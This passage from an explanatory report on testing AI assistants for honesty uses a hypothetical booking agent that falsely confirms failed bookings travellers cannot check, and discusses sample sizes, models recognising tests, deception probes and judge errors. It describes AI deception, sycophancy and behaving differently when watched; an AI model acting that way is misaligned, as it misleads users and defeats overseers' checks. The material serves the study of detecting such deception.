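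4. It tests every assistant before and after training. Two people who don't know the version or the stage of training decide whether each reply admits the failure.
5. Before looking at any results, it writes down the main comparison, which is how much the gap between visible and hidden cases changes.

Suppose the assistants with influenceable ratings admit the following shares of failures:

| | Visible failures | Hidden failures | Gap |
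|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| After training | 92% | 35% | 57 points |

The gap has widened by

(92 − 35) − (90 − 88) = 55 points

After training, the assistants admit slightly more visible failures and far fewer hidden ones. If they had become worse at reading error messages, they would have admitted fewer of both. A company that tested only visible failures would conclude that training had made the assistants more honest.

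The ratings would also look good. Suppose that travellers can't check any failures in normal use, that the assistant falsely confirms every failed booking it doesn't admit, and that travellers approve of 90% of confirmations and 30% of admissions, as before. With 20 failures in every 100 bookings, approval rises from 79.4% to 85.8%, although the assistant books no more seats.

The other arms help identify the cause of the decline. If assistants trained on accurate or noisy ratings still admit about 88% of hidden failures, the influenceable ratings caused it. If all twelve assistants admit only 35%, the cause is something they share, such as the training data.

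The company can then find out what kind of dishonesty it has produced. It can swap which claims travellers are able to check, and see whether the agent starts lying about the ones they no longer can. It can tell the agent that a round will be unrated but keep a commission for confirmed bookings, and see whether the agent also leaves out failures that travellers would notice. To separate lies from misreadings, it can ask fresh copies of the model what the tool's records show.

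If the assistants had admitted 92% of visible failures and 90% of hidden ones, that would have been evidence that they were robustly trustworthy. But the company would still have needed to check that the assistants had understood which travellers would receive an email in time.

### How many conversations and how many training runs

The number of test cases depends on the size of the difference. To compare two rates of deception, p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

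n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To tell 10% from 15% deception, each arm needs about 686 cases. By the same formula, about a dozen per arm would be enough to detect the invented drop from 88% to 35%.

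These cases must be independent. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of each of 70 requests, producing 700 conversations. If results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, each group provides about as much information as 1.8 independent cases, and all 700 conversations provide only about as much as 127.

Rare users need a separate sample, because a random audit of 100 conversations, as in the earlier example, has a 13% chance of missing a 2% subgroup entirely. With 149 conversations, the chance falls below 5%, but the developer might still see only one or two of these users. Collecting 686 of them at random would take about 34,300 conversations, so recruiting or simulating them makes more sense.

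A claim about the effect of training has to be tested on several training runs, because a second run with the same ratings might produce a different assistant. Ten thousand replies from one assistant give a precise measure of that assistant's behavior only. Williams and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the variation among conversations, so those margins don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

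In a test of whether influenceable ratings make assistants dishonest, each training run counts as one case. Suppose four assistants are trained on influenceable ratings and four on accurate ratings, and every assistant in the first group is less honest than every assistant in the second. If the type of rating made no difference, the groups would separate this completely, in either direction, only 2.9% of the time. With three runs per group, it would happen 10% of the time, so this simple comparison needs at least four per group to meet the usual 5% standard.

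### Agents that recognise a test

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, which is a particular problem for experiments with hidden failures. An assistant that suspects the company is grading its replies has a reason to treat every failure as visible. If it is conditionally honest, it will then admit hidden failures as often as visible ones and look robustly trustworthy.

Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the test conversations contained signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a substantive choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse.

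*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. Adding a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark lowered the rate to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

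Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The model succeeded in 61% of attempts where it correctly guessed what the test measured, but in only 23% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers warn that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

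*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found a smaller effect. In that study, models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The effect seems to vary with the model and the test, so a developer can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

A developer can use the tool in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) to measure how easily models recognise its test. It can also run the test with and without a line saying it is a test. A large difference in the model's behaviour is a warning, but a small one isn't reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test both times. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise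 tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Testing in the live service makes it harder for an agent to recognize a test. Company staff can pose as ordinary travellers and request bookings that will fail, which avoids misleading real customers. Small inconsistencies in the simulated error messages could still reveal the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

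### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an assistant writes that the traveller can't see the error, so it will claim success, few people would doubt that it is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as good evidence of deception in current models.

The absence of a deceptive statement is much weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues' assistant described harmful advice as good for the user, and Yang and colleagues' sellers often wrote that they would correct themselves while continuing to fabricate claims. Neither kind of reasoning would alert an inspector looking for an admission of deception.

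Written reasoning is also a poor source of labels for testing other ways of detecting deception. If researchers label a reply deceptive only when the model writes about deceiving someone, they count silent deception as honesty, and a detector that merely notices words about deception gets a perfect score. Smith and colleagues warn that this problem could become more serious if future models can plan a deception without writing it down, or learn that writing it down gets them caught.

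### Looking inside the model

To avoid relying on a model's words, some researchers use a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise honest and dishonest answers from the model's internal activity. A probe can be extremely accurate on the kind of dishonesty it learned from and still fail on another kind.

Wen and colleagues used a probe that had worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever it saw a certain trigger. On that model, the probe ranked a random flawed program as more suspicious than a random sound one 99.3% of the time. It did no better than chance on the errors of their own models, which were trained with RLHF.

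Probes trained to detect falsehoods can also miss sycophancy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. When tested on the kind of statement it was trained on, each probe ranked true above false more than 95% of the time. But when the model changed a correct answer to agree with a user, probes trained on other kinds of falsehood were right only about 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Trust ratings are especially likely to encourage this kind of dishonesty.

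A model may contain usable information about its honesty even when a probe fails. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of falsehood together, it worked well on all of them, including sycophancy. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also improved transfer by limiting probes to features that seemed to reflect deception in general. This closed 78% of the performance gap between transferred probes and probes trained directly on the new task for lies about insider trading, but only 25% for deliberate underperformance.

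A probe's success can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history in a small model, but it may have learned to recognise the form of the answers. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern that telling a model to be honest or deceptive can also change its writing style, which a probe might detect instead of deception. For the booking assistant, the company would need to train a probe on false confirmations and misleading answers that arose during the assistant's training, then test it on new ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites evidence that rewarding deception during training can weaken probes, so the company should repeat that test after every round of training.

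### Mistakes in the ground truth

The ground truth also contains errors. A passenger list may be out of date, and the people or programs that judge replies make mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 MASK examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

If a judge's error rates are the same for every assistant, the errors mainly shrink the measured differences between assistants. Suppose a judge misses 10% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. True lying rates of 10% and 15% then appear as 13.5% and 17.75%. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.25, but the more honest assistant still looks more honest.

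But training can change the judge's error rate. Suppose the assistant's lying rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but its lies become subtler and the judge misses 60% of them. The measured rate falls from 13.5% to 12%, so the assistant appears more honest. The company can guard against this by having people check a random sample of replies from before and after training, including replies that the automated judge passed.

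Even a perfect passenger list would leave out travellers whom the assistant talked out of a trip. To measure the harm to them, the company would have to follow everyone who asked for a booking, much as the study of surgical report cards covered all heart-attack patients.

### Why passing every test isn't proof

Suppose an assistant admits all 300 failures in a test. An assistant that lied about 1% of its failures would still pass such a test about 5% of the time, so a company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. If the company handles 100,000 failed bookings a year, the assistant could still send nearly 1,000 false confirmations. If the assistant admitted all 3,000 failures in a larger test, the upper limit would fall to about 0.1%.

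These limits apply only to cases like the ones in the test. An assistant might lie only to travellers who say they will have no phone signal until they reach the airport. It would pass a test that never mentions phone signal, no matter how many cases the test included. The company can add that case once it has thought of it, but the assistant may lie in response to some other detail that nobody has considered.

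A robustly trustworthy agent would be honest in an unlimited range of situations, including when it knows that nobody will check. One clear lie in a test shows that an agent falls short of this standard, but no number of honest answers can prove that it meets it, because an agent that is willing to lie may not yet have had a reason to. The company therefore has to keep comparing a random sample of live bookings with the passenger list after release, and repeat the check whenever it changes the model, the ratings or what travellers can see.
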